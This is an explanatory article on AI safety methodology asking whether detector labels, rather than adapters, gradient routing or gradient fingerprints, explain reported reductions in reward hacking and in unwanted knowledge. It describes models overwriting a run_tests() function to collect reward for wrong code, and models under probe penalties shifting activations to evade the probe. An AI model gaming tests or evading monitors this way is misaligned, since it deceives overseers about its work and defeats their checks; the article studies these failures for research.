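# When labels, rather than the claimed mechanism, explain a safety method's success

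## What does it mean for labels, rather than a mechanism, to explain a safety result?

AI safety methods often combine information about what researchers do not want, such as labelled examples of bad behaviour, with a component inside the model that should contain or remove it, such as a block of extra parameters. When a method works, researchers usually credit the component, but sometimes the information would have produced most of the result without it.

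Suppose, hypothetically, that a team trains a language model on programming exercises, and a grading program runs tests on each answer. The model learns to pass by overwriting the tests, and by the end of training it does so on 60% of the exercises. The team then trains again, this time with a detector that flags answers that tamper with the tests. Flagged answers update only an adapter, a small set of new parameters, which the team deletes after training. Cheating falls to 10%, and the team writes that the adapter captured the tendency to cheat. But cheating might have fallen as much if the team had discarded the flagged answers and trained without an adapter, and until somebody tries that, nobody knows whether the adapter captured anything.

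### The basic terms

The cheating in this case is *reward hacking*. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) define it in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* as exploiting flaws in a training environment to get high reward without fulfilling the human intent behind it. Their examples include flattering the user and bypassing the code that evaluates an answer.

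Reward hacking arises in *reinforcement learning*. The model produces answers, a grader turns each one into a number (the reward), and an update to the parameters makes high-reward answers more likely. A common recipe for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the DeepSeek team introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question GRPO samples a group of answers and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. In the simple form that the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gives, the advantage of answer *i* is

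A_i = R_i − (average R of the group).

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual fuller form, which also scales by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the model gives four answers to one exercise: an honest solution with reward 1, a hack with reward 1, and two failures with reward 0. The average reward is 0.5. The honest solution and the hack each have an advantage of +0.5, so training encourages them equally.

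A *detector* (many papers call it a monitor) is any classifier, rule or model that flags unwanted samples. The team can use its flags to change this calculation. With a *reward penalty*, the team lowers the reward of flagged answers. If the hack's reward drops from 1 to −1, the group average becomes 0, so the honest solution has an advantage of +1 and the hack −1. With *filtering*, which some papers call screening, the team leaves the hack out of training. The other three rewards average 1/3, so the honest solution has an advantage of +2/3, and the hack has no influence on the update. *Gradient routing* uses labels to choose which parameters a sample may update. The team later deletes the *forget part*, the parameters meant to hold the unwanted behaviour, and keeps the *retain part*.

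An *adapter* is a small set of new parameters that researchers attach to a trained model, usually while freezing the original ones. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the shorter dimension of B and A, called the rank, is 8, they hold 65,536 together. Because the adapter is separate from the original weights, a team can switch it off, which makes it a convenient forget part.

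A *steering vector* acts on activations, the lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as they process a text. As Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, most steering methods add the vector to the activations at a given layer and position while the model is running, to push the output towards or away from some concept. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a steering vector for a comparison method by taking the difference between the average activations over answers that hack and over answers that do not. Somebody has to sort the answers into those two groups first, so this kind of vector depends on labels.

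*Unlearning* methods try to erase particular knowledge, for instance about dangerous biology, from a model that has already acquired it.

A detector's *precision* is the share of flagged samples that are unwanted, and its *recall* is the share of unwanted samples that it flags. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology text with 44% precision at 98% recall. It missed 2% of the hazardous samples, but 56% of the samples it flagged were harmless, and filtering with it removed over 8% of the training data.

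### Supervision leakage and other kinds of leakage

*Supervision* means any information about which behaviour or data is wanted, such as labels, detector flags, rewards or a hand-made split of the data. The *claimed mechanism* is the component or process that researchers credit for their result. *Supervision leakage* here means that supervision affects the result by a path other than the claimed mechanism, so the mechanism gets credit for the supervision's effect. In the invented case, the flags are the supervision, the adapter is the claimed mechanism, and the other path is the rule that shields the rest of the model from flagged answers.

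Machine-learning researchers more often use "leakage" to mean that test information has entered training. The blog AI Snake Oil, in *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, compares this to giving away the answers before an exam. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in the preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define data leakage more broadly, as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it predicts that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. One of their eight types is the use of a feature that gives the answer away. For example, a study that aimed to predict high blood pressure used as an input whether the patient took drugs for it. The published version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), counts 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the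 running list on Kapoor and Narayanan's web page, which has the same title as the preprint, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

Data leakage makes a score wrong because the model would do worse on fresh data, whereas supervision leakage can leave the score correct. The invented team's model does cheat on only 10% of new exercises, but the team gives the wrong reason for it. Both errors can lead people to credit a sophisticated component for gains it didn't produce. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined papers that had reported that complex models predicted civil war better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Once they corrected the data leakage, the complex models did not do substantively better.

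Work on gradient routing uses "leakage" in a third sense. Shilov and colleagues mean information from the forget data that ends up in the parameters they keep. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left 144 million Spanish tokens (word pieces) unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters meant to hold Spanish, the model handled Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage figure measures where knowledge ended up, and a low value favors the method, but it does not by itself show how much of the method's success is due to its labels.

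Researchers were worried about misplaced credit before any of these safety methods existed. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed failure to identify the sources of empirical gains among four bad habits of their field. They argued that reviewers value technical novelty, so authors emphasise complex models even when the improvement came from data preprocessing or careful tuning of settings. They cited a study by Melis and colleagues, which found that a series of published improvements credited to new network architectures came from better tuning. When the models were compared on equal terms, the standard LSTM, a design hardly modified since 1997, performed best.

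The usual remedy is an ablation, which removes one component to see how much worse the method performs. Lipton and Steinhardt wanted more ablations, although they called ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method. It is not sufficient if removing the component also removes the labels. Ward and colleagues, whose method sends flagged answers into a deletable adapter, also ran it without routing, but that run did not use the detector. The difference between the two runs therefore reflects the combined effect of the flags and the routing. They did test two other uses of the detector's flags, reward penalties and filtering, in separate runs.

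### How supervision gets past the mechanism

Labels can affect the result most directly through the training signal. In the four-answer example, a penalty changed the hack's advantage from +0.5 to −1 without an adapter or steering vector. If a method combines such a penalty with a steering vector, the penalty alone may account for the whole improvement.

*Forced routing* is harder to notice. A fixed rule sends every flagged sample's update to a designated part of the model, whatever the learned component would have done. For direct updates to the retain part, this is like discarding the flagged sample. So a method with forced routing does something close to filtering even before its learned component contributes anything. It can differ from filtering in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the forget part can still shape which answers the model produces during training. And once flagged cheating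 has shaped the forget part, cheating that the detector misses may also be learned mostly there, a hypothesis called *absorption*. A real mechanism would have to work through these effects.

Supervision also enters when people decide which data a model sees. Filtering is an explicit example, but much selection happens before anyone thinks of it as part of a method. In *Position*, Lao (2026) makes this point about computer vision, where researchers call a method unsupervised if it needs no human labels. A photographer centres an object, someone compiling a dataset keeps the picture, and both choices affect what a model trained on that dataset learns. Lao warns that researchers may then credit their own method with properties, such as the ability to pick out objects, that came from a model someone else had pretrained on such data.

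Cues that merely accompany the label can also explain a result. Suppose one model wrote all the cheating examples in a training set and another wrote all the honest ones. Any component that can tell the two writers apart can separate cheating from honesty without having learned anything about cheating. The difference in source is a *confound*, meaning a difference between the compared conditions, other than the claimed mechanism, that could produce the result. A fixed prompt can mislead in a similar way. If every sample that shows an unwanted trait opens with the same sentence, the model may learn to show the trait only when that sentence is present, which is called *conditionalization*. Testers who leave the sentence out will then not see the trait.

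Labels can affect a result even when they are never used to update a model's parameters. A team might train twenty versions of a model, use the detector to count the hacks in each, and publish the best. Ward and colleagues report two similar choices in setting up comparison methods. They chose the size of a reward penalty partly by the rate of hacks that the detector could catch. They also used the detector before training to find candidate inoculation prompts, which are instructions present in training and absent afterwards. Neither choice is improper, but a method tuned this way has benefited from the detector even if its training loop uses no flags.

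### Splitting the credit

The invented team now runs two more versions. The first drops the adapter and just filters out the flagged answers. This is an *equal-label baseline*, a simple method with exactly the same supervision as the method under test. The second keeps the adapter and the routing but shuffles the flags, so the same number of answers go to the adapter but they are chosen at random. This is a *placebo arm*, which keeps the procedure the same but replaces the supposedly active ingredient, here the labels, with something meaningless. All the hacking rates are invented.

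| | No mechanism | With the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| No real labels | 60% | 55% (shuffled labels) |
| Real labels | 15% | 10% |

Write h(L, M) for the hacking rate, where L is 1 if the labels are real and M is 1 if the mechanism is present. The gain in the team's paper is h(0,0) − h(1,1) = 60 − 10 = 50 points. It breaks up as

[h(0,0) − h(1,0)] + [h(1,0) − h(1,1)] = 45 + 5.

With the labels held fixed, the mechanism gives a further 5-point reduction. If the mechanism is added first, it reduces 60 to 55, and the labels then reduce 55 to 10. The order makes no difference because the mechanism gives a 5-point reduction with or without real labels.

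A five-point reduction can still be worth having, since it removes a third of the hacking that remained after filtering. But its size depends on the baseline. If the team had chosen a less effective simple method that left hacking at 25%, the same adapter would appear to reduce hacking by 15 points.

The improvement can't be divided cleanly between the labels and the mechanism when the mechanism cannot work without labels. Suppose instead, again with invented figures, that labels alone reduce hacking from 60% to 40%, the mechanism with shuffled labels leaves it at 60%, and the two together reduce it to 10%. If we count the labels first, they account for 20 points of the reduction and the mechanism for 30. If we count the mechanism first, the labels account for all 50. The 30 points that depend on the order are an interaction, an effect that exists only when both ingredients are present. Averaging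 over the two orders would credit the mechanism with 15 points, but this is a convention that no experiment could show to be correct. Much of gradient routing may be like this, since a router with no labels has nothing to route by. There is still a definite answer to how much the mechanism adds, compared with a stated baseline, for someone who already has the labels.

### Why the difference matters

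A method that depends on its labels fails where the labels are missing or wrong. Ward and colleagues built a toy environment in which a model answers simple questions, such as the colour of a banana, and earns a small extra reward for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The detector flags the first three words but never "indeed". When they penalised flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. Random mistakes would have done less harm, because the model can learn to exploit a consistent error. Wong and colleagues likewise found that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it protects during training.

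A working mechanism would be valuable because it could catch kinds of cheating that nobody has foreseen and so nobody can label, which filtering cannot do. Misplaced credit also leads to bad decisions. If the invented team believes its own paper, it may cut back on the detector and keep the adapter, even though hacking goes back up to 55% in its own table once the flags carry no information.

Relying on labels is not a fault in itself. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote that falling into one of their patterns does not make a paper bad, and they admitted to several themselves. Lao accepts that every learning system needs assumptions and asks only that authors state which ones their method depends on. Ward and colleagues openly present their method as a way to use an imperfect detector. The invented team's result would also have been respectable if the team had written that its detector's flags brought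 hacking from 60% to 15% and that the adapter brought it down to 10%.

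## How far do detector labels alone reduce reward hacking?

A detector can stop most reward hacking without an adapter or a steering vector, at least when its labels are good. The best evidence is a benchmark in which Wong and colleagues let a small language model discover a loophole in its programming tests, then tried to prevent the hacking with only a detector and either a reward penalty or a filter. They published first results in December 2025, with three runs per condition, but some of these did not hold up in a larger study in November 2026, with ten runs per condition.

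### The run_tests() environment

The model is Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, and the tasks are medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but not that the model could write this function itself. If the answer defines its own run_tests(), that definition replaces the real one. The model can then collect full reward for a wrong solution by submitting a run_tests() that does nothing, or one that prints results without checking them.

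An answer earns 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes the tests, so a successful hack and an honest solution both earn 3.5. Wong and colleagues count an answer as a hack only if it passes the model's own tests and fails the real ones. If an answer overwrites run_tests() but also solves the problem, they classify it as a correct answer with an attempted hack.

Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In the 2025 runs, the team trained it with GRPO for 200 steps of 256 answers each, using three random seeds, which change the order of the problems. Without an intervention, the model discovered the loophole in every run, typically after 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked 79% of the time on test problems, where the evaluation function had a different name so that memorising "run_tests" would not be enough. In another 14% of cases, they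 solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. The clean baseline, trained the same way with the loophole closed, hacked about 0% of the time.

### Perfect labels

Labels with no further mechanism removed nearly all of the hacking. The team could always run the real tests, so it had a perfect detector for full hacks. The penalty subtracted 3.0 from the reward for each hack, leaving 0.5, the same reward as for a wrong answer that compiles. This cut hacking from 79% to about 0%, and filtering out the hacks instead cut it to 0.9%. The models in both conditions also solved more problems than the clean baseline, which surprised the team.

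The 0.9% was a more serious warning than it seemed. Suppose the model gives four answers to one problem: two honest failures with reward 0.5, a hack with 3.5, and a correct solution with 3.5 that also overwrites the tests. Filtering removes the hack. The other three rewards average 1.5, so the correct solution has an advantage of +2.0, and training encourages everything in it, including the overwriting. With the penalty, the hack's reward drops to 0.5 and the average of all four is 1.25. The correct solution still has an advantage of +2.25, but the hack now has an advantage of −0.75. Unlike filtering, the penalty therefore pushes the model away from overwriting the tests when it has no solution.

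In the 2026 runs, which lasted 400 steps, hacking broke out in four of ten seeds despite perfect filtering. Wong and colleagues count a run as an outbreak when hacks outnumber correct answers during training. They confirmed that the filter had removed every full hack. In the run they show in detail, most of the remaining answers were attempted hacks or correct solutions with overwritten tests. The labels were accurate under the team's definition of a hack, but that definition was too narrow for filtering. Dropping every answer that contained its own run_tests() should have prevented hacking from spreading this way.

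### Imperfect labels

Few real environments come with a perfect detector, so the team also tried worse ones. It made two by flipping the true labels at random until they were 90% or 70% accurate. At equal detector accuracy, penalties reduced hacking more than filtering did, but they also reduced coding ability more. Filtered models solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones across all the detectors. GRPO gives one reward to a whole answer, so a mistaken penalty on an honest solution also discourages the good code in it.

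The team then tried two detectors that did not look up the true label. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The other was a judge, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each answer and decided whether it was a hack. The probe's penalty led to 0% hacking, while filtering with the same probe failed in one of three runs. The judge was right only about half the time during training, yet its penalty still protected against hacking, while filtering with it failed in two of three runs.

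Filtering can fail abruptly with a poor detector because the model learns only from the answers that remain. In one run with the judge, the answers grew to over 1,000 tokens and the judge flagged nearly all of them. The model was then learning almost entirely from the few hacks the judge had missed.

Both detectors were given information about this particular loophole. The team trained the 2025 probe on answers from models that had already learned to hack, with labels from the real tests. The problems were held out, but the probe's training data included the same kind of cheating. The judge's instructions listed overwriting the evaluation function as an example. A team that did not know about the loophole could not have provided those labels or that example.

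In its 2026 work, the team used detectors built with less task-specific information. It trained a probe on general datasets of deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance, and gave a larger judge, Qwen3 235B, a generic description of reward hacking that left out the loophole. On labelled answers from the coding task, the probe detected 51% of hacks and the judge 67%. When the team used either detector as a penalty, reward hacking still occurred in most runs. The team still used some labels from the coding task to set the judge's threshold.

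A probe trained on hacks from the coding environment itself did much better. It caught 92% of them in testing, and when used as a penalty it suppressed hacking on the three seeds that had supplied its training data and on seven new ones. The comparison is not quite even, because these runs used easier problems, some of which had also been used to train the probe. Easier problems reduce hacking by themselves. With no detector, 60% of runs hacked on the easiest set, compared with 100% on the standard one. Still, a method that uses such a probe starts with a lot of information about the behaviour it is supposed to prevent.

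### Why an 80%-accurate probe did better than a 90%-accurate detector

In one of the 2025 results, the probe was right about 80% of the time during training, and its penalty left no hacking. The degraded detector was right 90% of the time, but its penalty left an average of 15% hacking. Accuracy therefore doesn't explain why the probe's penalty worked better.

Nearly all of the probe's errors were false positives, which explains much of the puzzle. A run of 200 steps produces 51,200 answers, and no run with the probe penalty contained more than three hacks. An accuracy of 80% therefore means that the probe wrongly flagged about 10,000 honest answers, and we can infer almost nothing from it about the probe's recall. The degraded detector, by contrast, was designed to miss 10% of hacks. The judge fits the same pattern as the probe, since it caught roughly 85 to 95% of hacks despite its low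 accuracy.

Missed hacks are expensive. With the 90%-accurate detector, a hack earns 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, or on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

This is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.5 + 3*p*, minus 0.3 for mistaken penalties. That equals the average reward for a hack when *p* is 20%, which is about how often Qwen3-4B solved these problems before training. On harder problems, hacking earned a higher average reward than an honest attempt. A penalty of 4.0 instead of 3.0 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but it would also have punished wrongly flagged honest answers more severely.

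The 2026 results support the idea that recall matters. When Wong and colleagues set the general deception probe to catch only 13% of hacks, the penalty did not reduce hacking. Lower thresholds caught more hacks and reduced hacking more, but the probe also flagged more honest answers, about 40% of them at the setting that caught 88% of hacks.

Random errors cannot explain the puzzle, because they are harder to exploit than consistent ones and so should have helped the detector that did worse. In the 2026 runs, the randomly degraded detectors matched or beat the general probe and the judge, even when they were less accurate. Wong and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness matters more than accuracy before training. Robustness probably explains part of the result, since the judge lost 43 percentage points of accuracy in the first three runs against it. But the 70%-accurate random detector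 also started with higher recall (70%) than the general probe (51%) or the judge (67%), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of random errors.

The probe might also have reacted to precursors of hacking, such as a correct solution that overwrites the tests. Under the narrow definition, these flags would count as false alarms and lower the probe's accuracy, but in practice they would discourage the habit early. The failure of perfect filtering shows that precursors matter. However, each run with the probe penalty had at most ten attempted hacks, too few to account for thousands of false alarms. The probe might still have penalised the first few attempts, which could be checked by looking up its scores on them.

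Chance alone may explain the rest. The 15% average came from one run that hacked, while the other two did not. If the probe penalty also failed in a third of runs on average, all three of its runs would still succeed with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. The 70%-accurate detector is another reason for caution. Its penalty made hacking much more rewarding, with an average reward of 1.4, yet none of its three runs ended with more than 20% hacking. With ten seeds, the more accurate of the randomly degraded detectors left less hacking, as expected. The original comparison is therefore weak evidence that the probe had found anything special inside the model.

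### Selecting samples by gradient fingerprint

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about where their labels come from. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, they propose a newer method, GRIFT, to recognise hacking by how training on an answer would change the model. For each answer, they attach small adapters to five layers and compute the gradient, the direction in which the adapters' parameters would move to make that answer more likely. They compress the gradient into 1,024 numbers, called the fingerprint. A clustering algorithm then divides the fingerprints into two groups without using any labels.

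Because the algorithm cannot identify which group contains the hacks, Wang and colleagues have a strong language model inspect the 16 answers nearest each group's centre, 32 in total. They score each remaining answer by its distance from the two centres.

They tested the method on tasks where the model can earn reward without reasoning properly. In the mathematics task, the prompt contains the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and the code task has a similar hint. The logic task is multiple choice, so the model can guess. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled new responses, kept those with a correct final answer, and used GRIFT to remove suspected hacks. Then they fine-tuned the model on the remaining responses. For comparison, they also selected responses at random or with TRACE, an earlier detector that checks how soon the model can produce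 a rewarded answer when its reasoning is cut short. The table gives percentage accuracy. For mathematics and code, an answer counts as correct only if the model still gets it right when the hint is wrong.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts, no loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | not applicable |
| Reinforcement learning, no intervention | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
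| Fine-tuning, random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning, TRACE selection | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning, GRIFT selection | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

Random selection is a control, since it keeps the sampling and fine-tuning but removes the information about hacking. In mathematics it raised accuracy by 1.5 points over the checkpoint, and GRIFT added another 5.1, so it matters which answers the model trains on. GRIFT's lead over TRACE is less certain. It is 2.1 points on 440 mathematics problems (about nine problems) and 3.1 points on 230 logic problems (about seven), and each condition has only one accuracy figure. In code, GRIFT leads TRACE by 7.9 points and was the only selection method that improved on the checkpoint.

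These comparisons do not show that the fingerprint caused the lead, because GRIFT also has 32 judgments from a strong model, GPT-5.3, while TRACE uses no labels. An equal-label baseline would give the same 32 judgments to a simpler detector and use it to filter the same pool of answers. Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for detection. They clustered the model's activations instead of its gradients and again assigned a meaning to each cluster. On the mathematics task, this method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.65 after five training steps, compared with 0.77 for GRIFT. By step 15 the scores were closer, at 0.61 and 0.67, and at step 20, when hacking dominated, both methods failed.

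This is decent evidence that gradients provide useful information beyond the labels, at least early in training. But nobody fine-tuned a model on the answers that the activation clusters would have selected, so the benefit for the final model is unknown. It would also help to know how well a model does after filtering with perfect labels, or with GPT-5.3 judging every answer. Wang and colleagues compared GRIFT with a judge that read every answer, but only for detection, and the judge was a weaker model, Qwen2.5 with 72 or 32 billion parameters. Having a frontier model read every answer would cost far more than having it judge 32. GRIFT's advantage may be that it needs fewer labels, which would still make its mechanism useful.

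### What a new mechanism has to beat

Anyone who proposes a new way to use a detector should compare it with both a penalty and a filter that use the same flags, because the two fail differently. A filter can let attempted hacks become more common, while a penalty can damage honest work or teach the model to evade the detector. In the 2026 runs, penalties based on a probe led the model to shift its internal activations so that the probe no longer detected hacks. Filtering with the probe avoided this shift, but the model could still exploit the probe's original mistakes.

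The simple methods also need proper tuning. In one task, a model that earned extra reward for detail in biographies learned to invent facts, and a penalty from the original judge did not help. Wong and colleagues then lowered the threshold for flagging, used a stronger judge and replaced some of the hardest subjects with easier ones. With these changes, the same kind of penalty eliminated the hacking. Restoring either the original threshold or the original judge undid much of the benefit. A new mechanism would therefore have looked very effective if it had been compared only with the penalty from the original judge.

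A fair comparison must measure harm to honest solutions as well as the hacking rate. *hacktrace* (2026), which applies probe penalties to the larger Qwen3-8B, measures how much penalty honest, passing solutions still receive late in training. It uses up to 16 seeds per condition. Three seeds are too few when most runs either hack heavily or hardly at all.

Some methods also reduce reward hacking without using a detector during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes an extra training term that keeps the model's predictions on the words of the prompt close to a reference model's, without constraining its answers. Hacking stayed below 3% on three tasks where it reached as much as 100% under ordinary training, and accuracy was as good or better. The tasks differ from the LeetCode benchmark, so the 3% can't be compared directly with the 0.9% from perfect filtering.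 If such results hold up, researchers who propose a mechanism that needs a detector will also have to show that it is worth the effort of obtaining labels.

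## Does gradient routing beat filtering when both use the same labels?

When the labels are complete and correct, gradient routing does not beat filtering, which removes the unwanted material about as well and does less harm to the rest of the model. When some of the unwanted data is unlabeled, gradient routing usually removes more than filtering, but it still harms general performance. Most of the evidence comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, where the goal is to remove knowledge of a subject rather than a habit of cheating.

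### How routing works

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. In their main language-model experiment, they add neurons to some of the network's layers, then train the whole network from scratch, using labels to determine which neurons each sample may change. Finally, they delete the added neurons (the forget part) and retrain very briefly on wanted data to repair the damage.

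Routing changes backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each part of a network should change to reduce its error. Backpropagation starts from the loss L, a number that measures the error, and works backwards. Write g(v) for the signal that sample *i* sends back to a unit *v*. Gradient routing multiplies the signal on each connection by a weight α:

g(v) = Σ α_i(v,u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v.

The sum runs over the units *u* that *v* feeds into, and g(L) = 1. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α_i(v,u) is 0, no gradient from sample *i* flows back along that connection. The α values don't change the forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction.

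Suppose a retain neuron *a* and a forget neuron *b* both feed into the output. For a story labelled as unwanted, the team sets α to 0 on *a*'s connection and 1 on *b*'s. Both neurons help predict the next word, but training on the story updates the weights leading into *b* and not those leading into *a*.

### Absorption, and how to test for it

A team with complete labels could discard all the unwanted data. Routing can remove more than filtering only if it also affects unwanted data that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues think it can do this through absorption. In their account, training on labelled samples creates features in the forget part that are useful for a broader subject. These features also help to predict unlabelled samples on that subject, because the forget part is active on those samples too. This leaves less error to correct, so the retain part does not learn the same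 features.

The test is to give routing and filtering the same labels, hide a growing share of them, and compare the results. Suppose 1,000 documents concern the unwanted subject and 200 of them have no label. Filtering drops the 800 labeled documents and trains on the other 200 as ordinary data. Routing prevents the 800 from updating the part of the network that will be kept, but lets the 200 update the whole network. Routing may also concentrate what the network learns from the 200 in the part that is later deleted, an effect called absorption. Without absorption, both methods should leave about the same amount of unwanted knowledge. If routing leaves less, the cause could be absorption or the general damage done by deleting part of a network.

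Cloud and colleagues ran this test with a 28-million-parameter model and 400,000 simple children's stories. The unwanted stories, a fifth of the total, were those that mention trees, forests or woodland. Whenever some of these stories lacked a label, routing raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did, both right after the deletion and after retraining on 64 tree stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing also raised the loss on the other stories, and this increase grew as the team routed more data.

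The team also tested DEMix, an older design in which each layer has one block for wanted data and another for unwanted data, and only one runs on each story. DEMix had the same labels and a deletable part, but it removed nothing unless every tree story was labelled. This fits the absorption hypothesis, because the block for unwanted data never runs on unlabelled stories and so cannot help predict them.

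But routing may have beaten filtering for other reasons. For the word "tree", the original neurons had an α of −0.75 instead of 0, so training pushed them away from predicting it, which filtering doesn't do. Cloud and colleagues were concerned about this, but preliminary measurements suggested that it was not the explanation. Compared with a model trained only on wanted stories, the routed model had a higher loss on the unrouted words in tree stories and a lower loss on the routed words.

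The deletion also damaged the routed model's language. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a model trained without tree stories evidently did not know what an oak was, but it wrote fluently about a shiny character called Bob who goes to a shop for thread. The routed model continued with "So one day it got a yummy." Some of its high loss on tree stories probably reflects broken grammar rather than missing knowledge.

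### Removing Spanish

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a less disruptive version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. They reserve about 3% of each block of the network as the forget part. For a sample labelled as unwanted, they compute all the gradients as usual and then set those of the retain part to zero, so the update is

(∇_forget, 0).

This is forced routing, with no push in the opposite direction. The method switches the forget part off for some of the wanted data, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled samples update the whole network. The older method blocked the signal at a neuron's output, which also distorted the signal to earlier layers and left the neuron's outgoing weights unprotected.

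Their first experiment, with the English and Spanish stories, used a 64-million-parameter model and 1.2 billion tokens of text. The language model Claude 3 Haiku did the Spanish translations. The team varied the share of Spanish labels they hid.

Shilov and colleagues also had to make sure that a high loss on Spanish meant the model lacked knowledge of Spanish. The loss on a word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. A model that guesses evenly among all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary has a loss of 10.8. If deletion leaves the model giving Spanish words a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8, worse than guessing. But this may be a shallow fault that a small adjustment would correct. They therefore calibrated every model before measuring it. They trained one correction per token on both Spanish and English text, and gave English 100 times the weight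 so that the correction would not make the model worse at English.

After calibration, the SGTM model still forgot more Spanish than the filtered model whenever any Spanish labels were missing. The filtered model's loss on Spanish fell quickly once even a few Spanish stories got past the filter. But the SGTM model had a higher loss on English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, it ended training about as good at English as the filtered model was 80% of the way through.

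A generally worse model would also do worse on Spanish, so the team compared the two methods at points in training where they had the same loss on English. SGTM still had higher loss on Spanish. This is better evidence for absorption than a comparison of final models, although the two methods did not use quite the same labels. SGTM also used labels identifying a quarter of the English stories as free of Spanish, which the filter did not use. A stronger baseline might have used those labels to train a better detector.

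The 0.7% leakage mentioned earlier comes from this experiment. Leakage was lower in larger models, and at 64 million parameters it stayed at 2% or less with up to 40% of the Spanish hidden. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. But Shilov and colleagues did not calibrate the losses they used to calculate leakage. If deletion made some Spanish words artificially improbable, the true leakage is higher.

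### Removing biology

The second experiment used more realistic labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own classifier, which assigned a topic to each article. The team hid no labels, but the labels still missed some biology because many articles on other topics contain it.

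The weak filter dropped only the biology articles, so it used the same labels as SGTM. The strict filter also dropped articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the other models, so they processed more of the remaining text.

To make the losses easier to interpret, the team fitted the curve ℓ = αC^(−β) to ordinary models, where ℓ is the loss, C is the training compute, and α is a constant. They used the curve to calculate how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach a given loss. The table shows this as a percentage of the compute used for the unfiltered model.

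| | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weak filter | 5 | 93 | 110 |
| Strict filter | 4 | 33 | 115 |
| SGTM | 1 | 62 | 95 |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. At any given loss on general knowledge, it also had a higher loss on biology than either filter. Removing military topics instead produced the same pattern.

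SGTM reduced general knowledge by 5% relative to the unfiltered model, or 6% in some of the paper's summaries. With the unfiltered model set at 100, SGTM ended at 95 and the weak filter at 110, so choosing SGTM over filtering with the same labels reduces general knowledge by about 14%. But it also reduces the remaining biology knowledge from 5% to 1%. Shilov and colleagues note that filtering already removed so much biology knowledge that it might be practical in this setting, though they argue that larger models could learn more from the few documents a filter misses.

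Other forms of routing did not beat filtering, even with the same labels. The 2024 method gave about the same trade-off as the weak filter, but it was so inefficient that its final losses only matched those the weak filter had reached a fifth of the way through training. Two looser versions of SGTM, which let biology articles update some shared weights, had a worse trade-off than both filters. So neither the labels alone nor routing in general can explain SGTM's result.

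### Does the forget part hold the knowledge?

On the table's scale, SGTM's model scored only 15 on biology before the team deleted the forget part, and 1 afterwards. If routing gathers biology in that part, the model should have scored higher before the deletion. Most of the reduction therefore came from training, when biology articles could update only a small part of the network, which is close to what filtering does. Routing's own contribution is the further reduction from 5, the weak filter's score, to 1.

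Shilov and colleagues also tried a version with a larger forget part and more shared weights. It learned biology much better, scoring 70 before the deletion. It scored 12 afterwards, compared with 5 for the weak filter, so it removed biology less effectively than filtering did. This version is useful to a developer who wants one model with the knowledge and one without it from a single training run.

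Gradients provide more direct evidence for absorption. Shilov and colleagues took a model trained on the bilingual stories with perfect labels, gave it new stories without masking, and measured the relative size of the updates, |∇θ|/|θ|, in each part. Even with no rule directing the updates, Spanish stories mostly changed the forget part and English stories mostly changed the retain part.

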